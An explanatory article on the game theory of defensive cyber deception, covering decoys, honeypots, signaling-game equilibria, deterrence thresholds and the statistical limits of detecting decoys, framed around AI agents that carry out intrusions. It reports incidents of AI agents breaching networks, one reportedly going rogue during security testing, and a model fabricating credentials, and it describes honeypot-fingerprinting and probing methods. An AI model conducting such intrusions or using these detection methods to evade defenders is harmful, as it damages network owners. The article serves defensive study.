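# The Game Theory of Deception Between Autonomous Agents That Cannot Verify Their Environment

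## Decoys, hidden information and equilibrium

Cyber deception defends a computer network by misleading intruders. Its most common tool is the decoy, a fake asset such as a machine, file or password that the defender plants among the real ones to waste intruders' effort or expose them. Since the 2000s, researchers have analysed the contest between defenders and intruders with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Intruders now include AI attackers, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of an intrusion with little or no human help.

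Suppose an AI attacker has got into a company's network with a stolen password. The network directory lists ten machines, with the name, operating system and software versions that each one reports. Seven do the company's work. The other three are honeypots, machines that do nothing except wait for an intruder, and the defender has given them similar names and software. The attacker can read the directory or connect to a machine and look at its files. Either way, all its information about the ten machines comes from those machines, and the defender chose what the honeypots display.

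Something close to this has happened, at least on the attacker's side. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had driven an intrusion into its production infrastructure from end to end. The agent reached a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that it did so during security testing.

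Such an attacker "cannot verify" its environment in the narrow sense that no trusted outside source can confirm which of the ten machines are real. Looking again only means inspecting the same machines, and an inventory file on a neighbouring server may be part of the trap. The attacker can still find evidence that a machine is real, such as years of untidy log files, which are tedious to fake. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on luring AI attackers into an isolated copy of the service they are attacking, lists trust in their environment as a known trait of such agents. They can also mislead themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described an espionage campaign whose operators had used Claude for most of the work, and noted that the model occasionally made up credentials or presented public information as a secret it had extracted.

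### Decoys, honeypots and honeytokens

The terms for these fakes overlap, and authors use them loosely. "Decoy" is the general term. MITRE's *Key Terms* (2022), a glossary for people who run such defences, describes a decoy as an imitation of a real artifact or system that diverts an adversary from the real thing. A honeypot is a decoy machine or service with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) gives this as the reason honeypots produce such clear alarms. On an ordinary server, by contrast, a monitoring system has to pick one bad login out of thousands of good ones.

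A honeytoken is a decoy like a honeypot, but it is a fake record, document or login instead of a computer. An article published by Symantec (2003) gives the example of a hospital that adds a medical record for a patient called John F. Kennedy to its database. No such patient exists, so an employee who opens the record is most likely prying. The article credits Augusto Paes de Barros with the word, though the trick is much older; map-makers drew towns that did not exist to catch copyists. The article also cautions that a confused employee can access a honeytoken by mistake, so contact with one, as with a honeypot, is strong evidence of an intruder but not proof.

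### Payoffs, beliefs and equilibrium

Game theorists call the hidden fact about each machine, whether it is real or a decoy, its type. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, with costs and risks already counted in. Let the payoffs in the ten-machine network be these:

| The attacker's choice | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a real machine | +10 | −10 |
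| Attack a decoy | −20 | +5 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 |

The attacker loses more by attacking a decoy (20) than it gains by attacking a real machine (10), because attacking a decoy makes the stolen password useless and reveals the attacker's methods to the defender. The defender gains modestly from that knowledge. The figures are invented, but the attacker's decisions depend only on the ratio of its gain to its loss.

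The attacker does not know any machine's type, so it has to act on a belief, which in game theory is just a probability. Its prior belief is the probability it assigns before seeing any evidence about the particular machine. If the attacker knows that about three in ten machines at companies like this one are honeypots, its prior belief that a given machine is real is 0.7. Attacking a machine picked at random is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1 on average, which is slightly better than withdrawing.

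Now the attacker notices in the directory that one machine runs badly outdated software. Honeypots often look like that, since their builders leave holes in them on purpose to draw intruders in. Say that eight honeypots in ten run outdated software and that, through neglect, two real machines in ten do. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior belief, the probability after the evidence. It multiplies the prior for each type by the chance of seeing the evidence if that type is the true one, and divides by the total:

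P(decoy | outdated) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The machine that looks easiest to break into is now more likely than not a decoy, and attacking it is worth about −9. For a machine with up-to-date software, the probability of being a decoy falls from 0.3 to about 0.1, and attacking it is worth about +7.

The weak point of this calculation is that the defender chose the 0.8. Once the defender notices that intruders avoid outdated machines, it can update the software on its honeypots, and the attacker's rule of thumb stops working. The attacker's right belief therefore depends on the defender's strategy, and the defender's best strategy depends on how the attacker will read the signs, so Bayes' rule alone cannot determine either.

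Game theory's usual answer is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would do better by changing only its own strategy. In a simple placement problem, the attacker attacks one of the ten addresses, and the defender decides beforehand which three hold honeypots. If the defender always uses the last three, an attacker that has found this out attacks one of the first seven and collects 10 every time. If the attacker always attacks the first address, the defender puts a honeypot there. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because either the attacker has hit a honeypot and would do better elsewhere, or it has missed them all and the defender would do better by moving one to the address attacked.

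The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player picks among its options at random with set probabilities. If the defender chooses the three honeypot addresses at random and the attacker chooses its target at random, with every address equally likely, each address holds a honeypot with probability 0.3. The attacker then expects +1 wherever it goes, and the defender is equally likely to catch it wherever the honeypots are. Neither gains by changing its strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The same logic applies to larger versions. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* describes a model by Sayed and colleagues in which the defender places honeypots along the connections of an attack graph, a map of the steps by which an intruder can move through a network. The equilibrium gives the placement probabilities that leave the defender least exploitable.

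An equilibrium describes where players' choices would settle. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, cautions that play may never get there, because real intrusions are often brief and both sides keep adapting. Zhu also notes that games in which every player knows all the others' payoffs are a poor fit for deception, because deception requires one side to know something the other does not.

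### Deception as a kind of game

*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) starts from an ordinary definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief or lack a true one. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) models deception in terms of information asymmetry, dynamics and strategic behaviour. The deceiver has private information, here the types of the ten machines. The interaction is dynamic because the deceiver moves first and the target sees the result before acting, sometimes over many rounds. Both sides act strategically. The deceiver spends resources on its tricks and chooses them by predicting the target's response, while the target knows it may be facing a trick and allows for that. A misleading machine name left over from an abandoned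 project may fool the attacker just as well, but it isn't strategic, because nobody chose it with the attacker's response in mind.

The defender ultimately wants to influence what the attacker does. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as manipulating the attacker's beliefs so that it chooses badly. The defender therefore doesn't need to convince the attacker of anything in particular. MITRE distinguishes deception that builds up one attractive wrong alternative from deception that only raises ambiguity, and notes that the first may be harder because it takes time and a carefully arranged series of false signals. Doubt can be enough with the payoffs above, since an attacker that puts the chance of a decoy at one half expects −5 from an attack and does better to leave.

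The survey by Pawlick and colleagues covers 24 articles and sorts defensive deception into six kinds:

- Perturbation adds noise to the sensitive data themselves, as when a phone gives a location service a slightly wrong position.
- Moving target defense keeps changing or randomising the network's configuration, so that what an attacker learned in reconnaissance goes out of date.
- Obfuscation buries the valuable thing among worthless ones; the browser extension TrackMeNot, for example, sends out random search queries to hide the user's real ones.
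- Mixing passes messages or identities through a shared exchange, such as the anonymity network Tor, so that an observer cannot link sender and receiver.
- Honey-x draws attackers to particular systems by dressing them up as valuable assets (the x stands for pot, net, token, user and so on).
- Attacker engagement does the same over an extended period, with the defender responding to the intruder's moves in order to waste its resources and gather intelligence.

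The first four kinds hide something true, and the last two plant something false. Decoys don't fit neatly into this scheme. The survey classes them as obfuscation because their main purpose is to hide the real thing, and it puts honeypots in a separate category because they exist to attract attention. MITRE uses "decoy" more broadly, for any imitation that diverts an attacker. That usage suits the ten machines better, because their three honeypots both hide the real machines and attract attention.

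An attacker that cannot verify its environment mainly faces a honey-x problem. Perturbation and mixing leave an intruder with less information, whereas a honeypot is designed to make it act on a specific falsehood and suffer for it. The problem also has a compact mathematical form, because the only uncertainty is one hidden fact about each machine. Researchers have mostly tested AI attackers with honeypots, honeytokens and fake vulnerabilities, so honey-x is the kind of deception for which theory can be compared with experiment. Attacker engagement becomes relevant when the encounter lasts long enough for either side to learn from it.

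### Why defenders turned to formal models

Researchers turned to game theory because a honeypot is useless if everyone recognises it. *Deception in Honeynets* (Garg and Grosu, 2007) starts from the observation that attackers may identify honeypots and avoid them. The administrators of a honeynet, a network of honeypots, therefore have to deceive attackers into attacking it. The paper models this as a game of imperfect information, in which a player must move without having seen every earlier move.

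If attackers avoid honeypots, a defender can protect a real machine by making it look like one. Carroll and Grosu (2011), in *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security*, modelled a defender who can disguise honeypots as normal systems and normal systems as honeypots. In their signaling game, the defender knows each machine's type and chooses how to present it, and the attacker acts on what it sees. Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, asked how the design of honeypots should change once the attacker can detect deception with some probability. Intuition is a poor guide to such questions because each improvement on one side changes the value of the other side's evidence. For example, outdated software is a good warning sign of a honeypot only until the defender knows that the attacker is looking for it.

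### When software plays both sides

For most of the field's history, game theorists thought of players as people, or as organisations in which people made the decisions. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out that the old theorems still hold when the players are AI agents, but the questions that deserve attention change.

The clearest difference between AI and human attackers is speed. In the campaign Anthropic described, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and at its peak made thousands of requests, often several per second, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) cites a case from the security company Palo Alto Networks in which one person using a frontier model breached a company network in under ten hours, which would have taken several human attackers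 about two weeks. Defenders also use AI. Hugging Face said it had detected and analysed its intruder largely with AI.

Honeypots make speed risky for an attacker. In November 2026 Google attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's view that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. In the ten-machine network, an intruder that connects to three machines at random has a 71 per cent chance of touching at least one honeypot, and one that connects to five has a 92 per cent chance. An attacker in a hurry therefore gives the defender more alarms, which help if something on the defender's side reacts before the attack is over.

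Honeypots have traditionally been useful partly because they use up a human intruder's time and patience. A software attacker does not lose patience, although its operator still pays for the computing. The operator can also run many copies at once, and *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that one can erase an AI's memory or watch it in a simulated environment. Identical copies let the attacker search more widely, but they are likely to share blind spots, so a decoy that fools one will tend to fool the others.

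Worms and scanning scripts have hit honeypots for decades, but a script follows a fixed sequence whatever it finds. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) contrasts this with an AI attacker, which can interpret what it finds and reconsider whether a suspicious machine is worth more effort. An AI attacker is therefore much closer than a script to the attacker in the formal models, which revises its beliefs and weighs payoffs.

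Either side can now test an opponent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, before the real encounter, and this is probably the change that matters most for the theory. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) observes that an AI agent's behaviour follows from its code, so an opponent can sometimes predict it by running a copy. A defender who expects intruders to use a certain public model can test that model a thousand times on each draft of a honeypot and keep the draft that fools it most often. Attackers can rehearse too, and *Rouxii* (2026) tests whether an AI attacker makes better decisions when given the known signs of a honeypot. Rehearsal is less reliable when the defender doesn't know what instructions or extra tools the intruder has added to the model, which is usually the case. It also fails to predict a single move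 if the agent uses a source of randomness that the simulator cannot reproduce. A thousand trials then give the defender only the odds of each move, so a mixed strategy remains useful even for a player whose code the opponent can run.

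## Decoys that the attacker cannot detect

The contest is easiest to analyse when the attacker cannot test a machine. The attacker sees what the defender displays, knows roughly how common honeypots are, and must choose whether to attack. Carroll and Grosu's signaling game describes this situation, with the defender as sender and the attacker as receiver. Pawlick and Zhu adapted the game and its payoffs, and their version is the numerical example from here on.

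### The game step by step

The game concerns one machine at a time.

1. Chance draws the machine's type, which is real with probability p and honeypot with probability 1 − p. In a network, p is the share of machines that are real, and both players know it.
2. The defender, who knows the type, labels the machine "real" or "honeypot". Either label may be false.
3. The attacker sees the label but not the type, and either attacks or withdraws.
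4. Each player receives a payoff that depends on the type and on the attacker's action. The label itself costs nothing.

A label here means everything an intruder can see from outside, such as the machine's name, software versions and files.

Carroll and Grosu gave the attacker one more option, which was to test a machine before attacking. The test cost something whatever the machine's type, and it reduced the damage if the machine was a honeypot. Pawlick and Zhu left this option out because they treat detection separately, as a test that can fail. Their payoffs are these:

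| Outcome | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a real machine | +15 | −10 |
| Attack on a honeypot | −22 | +5 |
| Withdrawal from a real machine | 0 | +1 |
| Withdrawal from a honeypot | 0 | 0 |

The 15 is the attacker's gain from a real machine minus the cost of the attack. The 22 is that cost plus the further harm of being observed. Unlike the rounder figures used earlier for the ten-machine network, these include a benefit of +1 to the defender when a real machine survives.

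### Equilibrium with beliefs

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium adds beliefs to the Nash equilibrium. It consists of a labelling strategy, an attack strategy and a set of beliefs that meet three conditions:

- For each type of machine, no other label would give the defender a higher payoff, given how the attacker responds to labels.
- For each label, no other action would give the attacker a higher expected payoff, given its belief about machines with that label.
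- The attacker's beliefs follow from the defender's labelling strategy by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies.

Write σ(label | type) for the probability that the defender puts a given label on a machine of a given type. The third condition then requires

P(real | label) = p · σ(label | real) / [p · σ(label | real) + (1 − p) · σ(label | honeypot)].

If the defender never uses a label, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and the attacker may hold any belief about a machine with that label.

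Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, sort equilibria by how much the labels reveal. In a separating equilibrium, the two types always carry different labels, so the attacker can infer the type with certainty. In a pooling equilibrium, the defender labels both types the same way, so the attacker learns nothing from the labels. In a partially separating equilibrium, the labels shift the attacker's belief but leave it uncertain.

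### Why the labels cannot help the attacker

No separating equilibrium exists in this game. If the defender labels every machine truthfully, the attacker attacks only the machines labelled "real", and the defender loses 10 on each. If the defender labelled one of these "honeypot" instead, the attacker would withdraw and the defender would receive 1. The defender also gains by labelling a honeypot "real", since it receives 5 if the honeypot is attacked and nothing if the label is truthful. Truthful labelling therefore cannot be an equilibrium. Swapping all the labels fails for the same reason, because an attacker that knows the strategy reads them backwards. The result holds for any payoffs under which labelling carries no penalty, the attacker wants to guess the type correctly and the defender wants it to guess wrongly.

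A similar argument shows that in every equilibrium the attacker treats both labels alike. If it attacked machines with one label more often, the defender would put the less-attacked label on all its real machines and the other on all its honeypots. The less-attacked label would then mark only real machines, so the attacker should always attack those, which contradicts the assumption that it attacks them less often.

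The simplest equilibria of this kind are pooling ones, in which, for example, the defender labels every machine "real". The attacker learns nothing from the label, so its belief stays at p. The equilibrium also depends on how the attacker would respond to the unused label, "honeypot". If the attacker attacks machines labelled "real", it must also be willing to attack one labelled "honeypot", or the defender would relabel its real machines. This requires the attacker, on seeing the "honeypot" label, to put the chance of a honeypot at 15/37 (about 41 per cent) or less. If the attacker instead withdraws from machines labelled "real", it must put that chance at 15/37 or more, or the defender could use the "honeypot" label to lure it into honeypots.

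### The deterrence threshold

Since labels don't matter, the attacker decides by p alone. An attack is worth

15p − 22(1 − p) = 37p − 22,

which is positive when p is above 22/37, or about 59.5 per cent. This is the deterrence threshold, the share of real machines below which an attacker who cannot tell them apart prefers to withdraw. If G is the attacker's gain from a real machine and L its loss on a honeypot, the threshold is L/(G + L). Put another way, the defender needs slightly more than G/L honeypots for each real machine, which is 0.68 here. Anything that changes G or L, including cheaper attacks, moves the threshold.

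The defender's payoffs do not enter the formula, but they determine how much the threshold matters to the defender. Suppose the defender adds more honeypots to the earlier network of seven real machines and three honeypots. The game treats each machine separately, so the attacker attacks every machine or none.

| Honeypots beside seven real machines | Attacker's total from attacking all | What the attacker does | Defender's total |
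|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +39 | attacks | −55 |
| 4 | +17 | attacks | −50 |
| 5 | −5 | withdraws | +7 |
| 6 | −5 − 22 = −27 | withdraws | +7 |

The fourth honeypot improves the defender's total by 5, the value of observing one more attack. The fifth improves it by 57. The sixth adds nothing because the attacker has already withdrawn. A real intruder that hits a honeypot may lose access at once and never reach the remaining machines, so the totals exaggerate the damage, but the attacker still switches from attacking to withdrawing at the same point.

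### A small change with a large effect

Pawlick and Zhu describe the same effect for large networks in terms of the average payoff per machine. With 40 per cent honeypots, an attack yields 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 22 = +0.2, so the attacker attacks everything and the defender gets 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −4. With 41 per cent, an attack would yield −0.17, so the attacker withdraws and the defender gets +0.59. The attacker's payoff changes smoothly because the attacker is almost indifferent between attacking and withdrawing near the threshold. The defender's payoff jumps by about 4.6 because the defender does much better when the attacker withdraws.

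A defender who trusted these numbers would keep honeypots at just over 40.5 per cent. Pawlick and Zhu caution in a footnote that a "malicious" attacker might accept a small loss to inflict a large one. At the threshold, such an attacker's loss is smallest relative to the damage it does. With 41 per cent honeypots, an attacker that attacks anyway loses 0.17 per machine, while the defender loses 4.44.

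In the running example, a spiteful attacker that counts a tenth of the defender's loss as its own gain keeps attacking until honeypots make up about 42 per cent of the machines. One that counts the whole loss stops at about 49 per cent. Seven honeypots beside the seven real machines would deter even the second attacker, so spite calls for a modest safety margin but doesn't undermine deterrence.

An attacker's mistakes have much the same effect as spite. Solutions to security games often assume that an attacker indifferent between options picks the one best for the defender. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) studied decoy placement against an attacker that chooses better options more often than worse ones. In one of their games, the standard solution made nine targets equally attractive to the attacker. An attacker that spread its attacks evenly over the nine left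 the defender about 17 points worse off than the solution had predicted.

If the attacker in the running example follows the same rule of imperfect choice, with the rationality parameter set to 1, it attacks about 46 per cent of the time at 41 per cent honeypots, and the defender's payoff falls from +0.59 to −1.4. At 50 per cent honeypots the attacker attacks only 3 per cent of the time, and the defender still gets about +0.4.

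### How well the assumptions hold

The calculation so far requires the defender to know the attacker's payoffs. *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games* (Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues, 2019) calls perfect knowledge of the attacker's preferences unrealistic and builds uncertainty about them into its model. Near the threshold, a small error can make deterrence fail. If the attacker gains 16 from a real machine when the defender thinks it gains 15, a network with 41 per cent honeypots no longer deters it. An attacker that gains 100 from a real machine and still loses 22 on a honeypot will attack unless the defender runs more than four honeypots for every real machine. Deterrence therefore takes the fewest honeypots per real machine where the machines are worth least to the attacker.

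Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, criticise Carroll and Grosu's payoffs as arbitrary constants unconnected to measured risk. They propose to estimate an attacker's chance of success from standard vulnerability scores and the defender's loss from financial simulations. For the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts, they estimate a 74 per cent chance of success and an expected yearly loss of about $93 million. The threshold also requires the attacker's loss on a honeypot, which neither figure provides. A defender can only guess at that loss, because it depends on how much the attacker values its secrecy and its tools.

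Both players also have to know p, which is hard to estimate on the public internet. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) examined about 150,000 internet addresses that appeared to run industrial control systems, the computers that operate equipment such as power stations. It classed about 15 per cent as honeypots in April 2024 and 25 per cent in January 2025, and the share reached 92 per cent for some industrial protocols. An earlier study it reviews found 1,174 honeypots against 100,766 devices, or about 1 per cent.

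Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, cut the apparent number of exposed medical-imaging servers by 39 per cent by filtering out honeypots and other false results. Honeypots account for only part of that drop, because the filter also removed malformed responses and network telescopes, which are unused address ranges that record stray traffic.

With the payoffs above, attacking is still well worthwhile when 15 or 25 per cent of targets are honeypots, but hopeless when 92 per cent are. An attacker that relied on the overall average would misjudge many individual protocols. The uncertainty is even greater inside a company's network, because outsiders cannot survey it.

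An attacker acts on its estimate of the share of honeypots, even when that estimate is wrong, but the defender's payoff depends on the true share. If only 5 per cent of a company's machines are honeypots but intruders believe that half are, they withdraw, and the defender gets +0.95 per machine instead of −9.25. In *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007) suggested that defenders spread stories about deceptive machines even if they had none. Such a bluff lies outside the equilibrium, in which the attacker's prior is correct, and it works only until attackers find out the true share.

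These games are called cheap talk because the sender can choose any label without penalty. Pawlick and colleagues explain in their 2018 paper that the deception in such games is also undetectable. The economist Navin Kartik studied games in which lying carries a penalty. If the penalty is zero, the game is cheap talk, and if it is infinite, the sender can only tell the truth or stay silent.

In the running example, under truthful labelling, the defender would gain 11 by disguising a real machine, which raises its payoff from −10 to +1, and 5 by disguising a honeypot. Truthful labels become an equilibrium only if disguising a real machine costs more than 11 and disguising a honeypot costs more than 5. Changing a machine's name costs almost nothing, but filling a honeypot with years of believable files and traffic may cost more than one observed attack is worth.

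### Real machines that cannot disguise themselves

The remaining assumption is that the defender can disguise real machines as easily as honeypots. Rowe and colleagues proposed doing so with "fake honeypots", ordinary computers that carry the signs of a trap, such as names of known honeypot tools, unusually few files or delayed responses. They reasoned that an intruder abandons a machine when finishing the attack seems to take more work than starting again elsewhere. In their example, an attack takes 31 minutes in total, and an intruder that estimates a 50% chance that the machine is a honeypot should leave if more than about 18 minutes remain.

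Their evidence that this works on real attackers is thin. Attacks on a machine they ran decreased over time, which they took as a possible sign that it was scaring intruders away, but the machine was a real honeypot with no other function. A working server, such as one that handles payroll, could not delete most of its files or answer slowly without also driving away its users.

*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this objection. In its game, a machine's signal is how lively it looks. The defender cannot choose this signal for real machines, because their activity depends on the work they do. A fixed share γ of real machines looks lively and the rest look quiet. The defender chooses only how its honeypots behave, and it pays upkeep on every honeypot and extra for each one it makes look lively. The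 attacker gains more from lively real machines than from quiet ones, and loses more on lively honeypots.

The equilibrium depends on the honeypot share, with two thresholds where the running example has one. The logic is the G/L rule applied to each group of machines. In Xu and colleagues' worked example, the attacker gains 30 from a lively real machine and loses 110 on a lively honeypot, so the defender needs 30/110, or 0.27, honeypots for each lively real machine to make that group unprofitable. Among quiet machines the gain is 10 and the loss 20, so the defender needs 0.5 for each quiet real machine. If half the real machines are lively, the thresholds fall at honeypot shares of about 12 and 28 per cent:

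| Honeypot share | Honeypots that look lively | Attacks on lively machines | Attacks on quiet machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12% | All | Always | Always |
| 12% to 28% | A falling share, from all to about 35% | 90% of the time | Always |
| Above 28% | About 35% or fewer | 80% of the time | Never |

Below 12 per cent, there are too few honeypots to make even the lively group risky. Between 12 and 28 per cent, there are enough to make the lively group risky, but not both groups. Above 28 per cent, the surplus honeypots stay quiet and make the quiet group too dangerous to attack.

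Even then the attacker keeps attacking lively machines, whereas in the running example it never does so once honeypots pass the threshold. If it stopped, the defender would gain nothing by making honeypots look lively and would let them all go quiet, so every lively machine would be safe to attack. In equilibrium the attacker attacks lively machines just often enough for a lively honeypot to earn back its additional cost. In the example that cost is 80 and an observed attack on a lively honeypot is worth 100, so the attack rate is 80 per cent.

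The defender's payoff still jumps under the changed assumptions. Xu and colleagues measure this payoff per real machine, including the honeypots' gains and costs. When half the real machines are lively, it rises from about −26 just below the upper threshold to about −18 just above it. They prove that the best honeypot share always lies at one of the two thresholds.

They also report that the lower threshold becomes the better choice once at least 79 per cent of real machines are lively. The payoff equations they print for the example contradict this, giving a higher payoff at the upper threshold throughout. With 85 per cent lively, for instance, the payoff is about −29 at the upper threshold and −34 at the lower.

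The attack rate above the upper threshold rises with the cost of a convincing decoy. If making a honeypot look lively cost 10 instead of 80, the attacker would attack lively machines 10 per cent of the time, and as the cost approached zero, the attacks would nearly stop.

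## When a decoy can be told from a real machine

In the games so far, the attacker sees only what the defender displays and cannot check it. A real intruder can usually examine a machine before attacking it, for example by comparing its responses with those of known honeypot software. A detector is any test that raises an alarm more often on deception than on the truth. For now, let β be the chance of an alarm when the machine is a decoy (the true-positive rate) and α the chance of an alarm when it is real (the false-positive rate). In the ten-machine network, the rule "outdated software means a honeypot" was a detector with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2.

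### The limit on any detector

An observation x is everything the attacker has collected about a machine. Let D(x) be the probability that a decoy produces this observation, and R(x) the probability that a real machine does. A detector is a rule that raises the alarm for some observations and not for others. Its β is the sum of D(x) over the alarming observations and its α is the sum of R(x) over the same ones, so

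β − α = sum of [D(x) − R(x)] over the alarming observations.

This sum is largest when the rule raises the alarm for exactly those observations that are more common on decoys than on real machines. Statisticians call the largest value the total variation distance between D and R, and no detector's β − α can exceed it. The distance is 0 if decoys and real machines produce every observation equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one.

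Suppose the attacker looks only at how many files a machine holds, with these invented frequencies:

| Files on the machine | Decoys | Real machines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50% | 10% | +40 |
| Some | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Many | 20% | 60% | −40 |

An attacker that skips machines with almost no files will avoid 50% of decoys (β = 0.5) and 10% of real machines (α = 0.1). A more cautious one that skips every machine without many files will avoid 80% of decoys (β = 0.8) but also 40% of real machines (α = 0.4). In both cases β − α is 0.4, which is the total variation distance, and no other rule based on file counts can achieve a larger difference.

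The bound applies to a person, a script and a model trained on a million machines. Training teaches the attacker what D and R are but doesn't change them, so no amount of training lets an attacker detect a decoy that behaves identically to a real machine. An attacker can fall far short of the bound by misreading the evidence, as the AI attacker in *Rouxii* did until its instructions explained the known signs of a honeypot.

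*A Hypothesis Testing-based Framework for Cyber Deception with Sludging* (Kumar, Brahma and colleagues, 2024) models an attacker that scans two servers, one real and one a decoy, and a defender that can falsify some of the features the scan returns. The attacker is called "blind" when its observations are equally likely on both types of server. If the defender can falsify every feature, its best policy is to flip each one half of the time, since an attacker can reverse a feature that is always false. If it can falsify fewer than half of the features, it cannot blind the attacker.

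In their numerical example, the attacker picks the wrong server 17 per cent of the time when the defender can falsify a tenth of the features, and 31 per cent when it can falsify half. An attacker that ignored the scan and always picked the more likely server would also be wrong 31 per cent of the time. The result depends on the attacker not knowing which features the defender can falsify, because an attacker that knew would rely on the others.

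### How honeypots differ in practice

Most honeypots differ considerably from the machines they imitate. In *Bitter Harvest*, Vetterl and Clayton (2018) studied honeypots that imitate a network service without running the genuine server software. These honeypots rely on general-purpose libraries, which follow the same published standards as genuine servers but handle ambiguities in those standards differently. The researchers sent many slightly varied requests to nine honeypot programs and to genuine servers, chose the requests that produced the most distinctive replies, and scanned the internet with them. They found 7,605 honeypots at 6,125 addresses.

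Many operators had made their honeypots easier to recognise. Twenty-seven per cent of the honeypots that imitated remote-login (SSH) servers had not been updated for 31 months. About a fifth shared a cryptographic key that should have been unique with another honeypot, so an attacker that recognised one could recognise its copies. Vetterl and Clayton concluded that the only robust fix is to build honeypots from the same code as the systems they imitate, which would remove the differences that come from using separate code.

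*A Review of Honeypots* (2026) covers 64 papers on recognising the simpler kinds of honeypot, which imitate services without offering a full operating system. The most common cue is a fixed greeting or other default setting. More elaborate honeypots accept commands but do not apply their effects consistently. Honeypots that use a language model to write their replies avoid fixed answers, but they may not keep track of their earlier replies. Few papers rely on response times, because ordinary network delays obscure the differences between decoys and real machines.

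Even a honeypot with perfect software would differ from a real machine in some ways. A botnet operator may trust a newly captured machine only after it has taken part in an attack on others, and a responsible defender cannot let a honeypot do that.

*Rouxii* describes about one in five apparent industrial devices on the internet as honeypots or otherwise anomalous. Mladenov and colleagues measured 15 and 25 per cent nine months apart. Their 15 per cent, for April 2024, includes doubtful cases and falls to about 10 per cent if only machines classified with medium or high confidence are counted.

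They identified most honeypots by circumstantial cues, such as a supposed factory controller located at a commercial hosting company. To check these cues, they applied them to 1,612 honeypots that they had already recognised by flaws in how they imitated fuel-tank gauges, and the cues caught 99.8 per cent. However, these honeypots all had known flaws, and a carefully built one might escape both methods. Surveys of this kind count the honeypots that are easy to recognise, so an attacker cannot learn from them how many good ones it has missed.

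### Repeated probing

Even a small difference between decoys and real machines can be enough to tell them apart if the attacker can test often. Consider a test that alarms 55 per cent of the time on decoys and 45 per cent of the time on real machines, perhaps because decoys tend to answer a little more slowly. A single run is nearly useless. Suppose the attacker makes 100 independent runs and calls the machine a decoy if more than half of them alarm, tossing a coin if exactly half do. The attacker will then label about 84 per cent of decoys and 16 per cent of real machines as decoys. With 400 runs, the figures are about 98 and 2 per cent.

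Over 100 runs, a decoy produces 55 alarms on average and a real machine 45, and chance typically moves either count by about 5. Over 400 runs, the averages are 220 and 180, but chance typically moves either count by only about 10. The difference between the averages grows in proportion to the number of runs, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. If the test alarmed 50.5 per cent of the time on decoys and 49.5 per cent on real machines, the attacker would need about 40,000 runs to match the accuracy of 400 runs here.

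The total variation bound still holds, but the observation is now the whole series of results. If the runs are independent and the decoy differs from the real machine by exactly zero in each one, the difference stays zero over any number of runs. Otherwise, it grows with the length of the series, and the decoy can eventually be told from the real machine.

Independence is a strong assumption, because runs on the same machine share its hardware, software and place in the network. A real machine on a slow connection will look like a decoy every time. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of 0.1, 100 runs give about as much information as nine independent ones, and no number of runs gives more than ten would. Even with unlimited runs, majority voting does little better than flagging 62 per cent of decoys while wrongly flagging 38 per cent of real machines.

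Vetterl and Clayton's results suggest that different tests can also share errors. With their best request, the false-positive rate and the rate of missed honeypots were both 1.83 per cent at the threshold where the two were equal. Adding the second-best request reduced this only to 1.32 per cent. They had no outside list of true honeypots, so they measured these errors against their own fuller analysis of the replies. If the two requests' errors had been independent and their scores roughly normally distributed, the combined rate would have been below 0.2 per cent. An attacker therefore gains more from combining unrelated cues than from repeating one. *A Review of Honeypots* finds that probing in several stages is the most common approach in the literature.

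Even a detector with β = 0.98 and α = 0.02 gives mostly false alarms when decoys are rare. If a quarter of the machines are honeypots, 94 per cent of alarms are correct. If one in a hundred is a honeypot, only 33 per cent are correct, so most of the machines an attacker avoids by heeding the alarms are real.

### When to stop probing

Each test takes time and may alert the defender. The attacker therefore faces a stopping problem, in which it must decide after every test whether to attack, leave or test again. Suppose half the machines in the running example are honeypots, so an attacker without a detector withdraws. Suppose also that each run of the 55/45 test reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.01, and that the attacker attacks every machine the majority vote does not flag.

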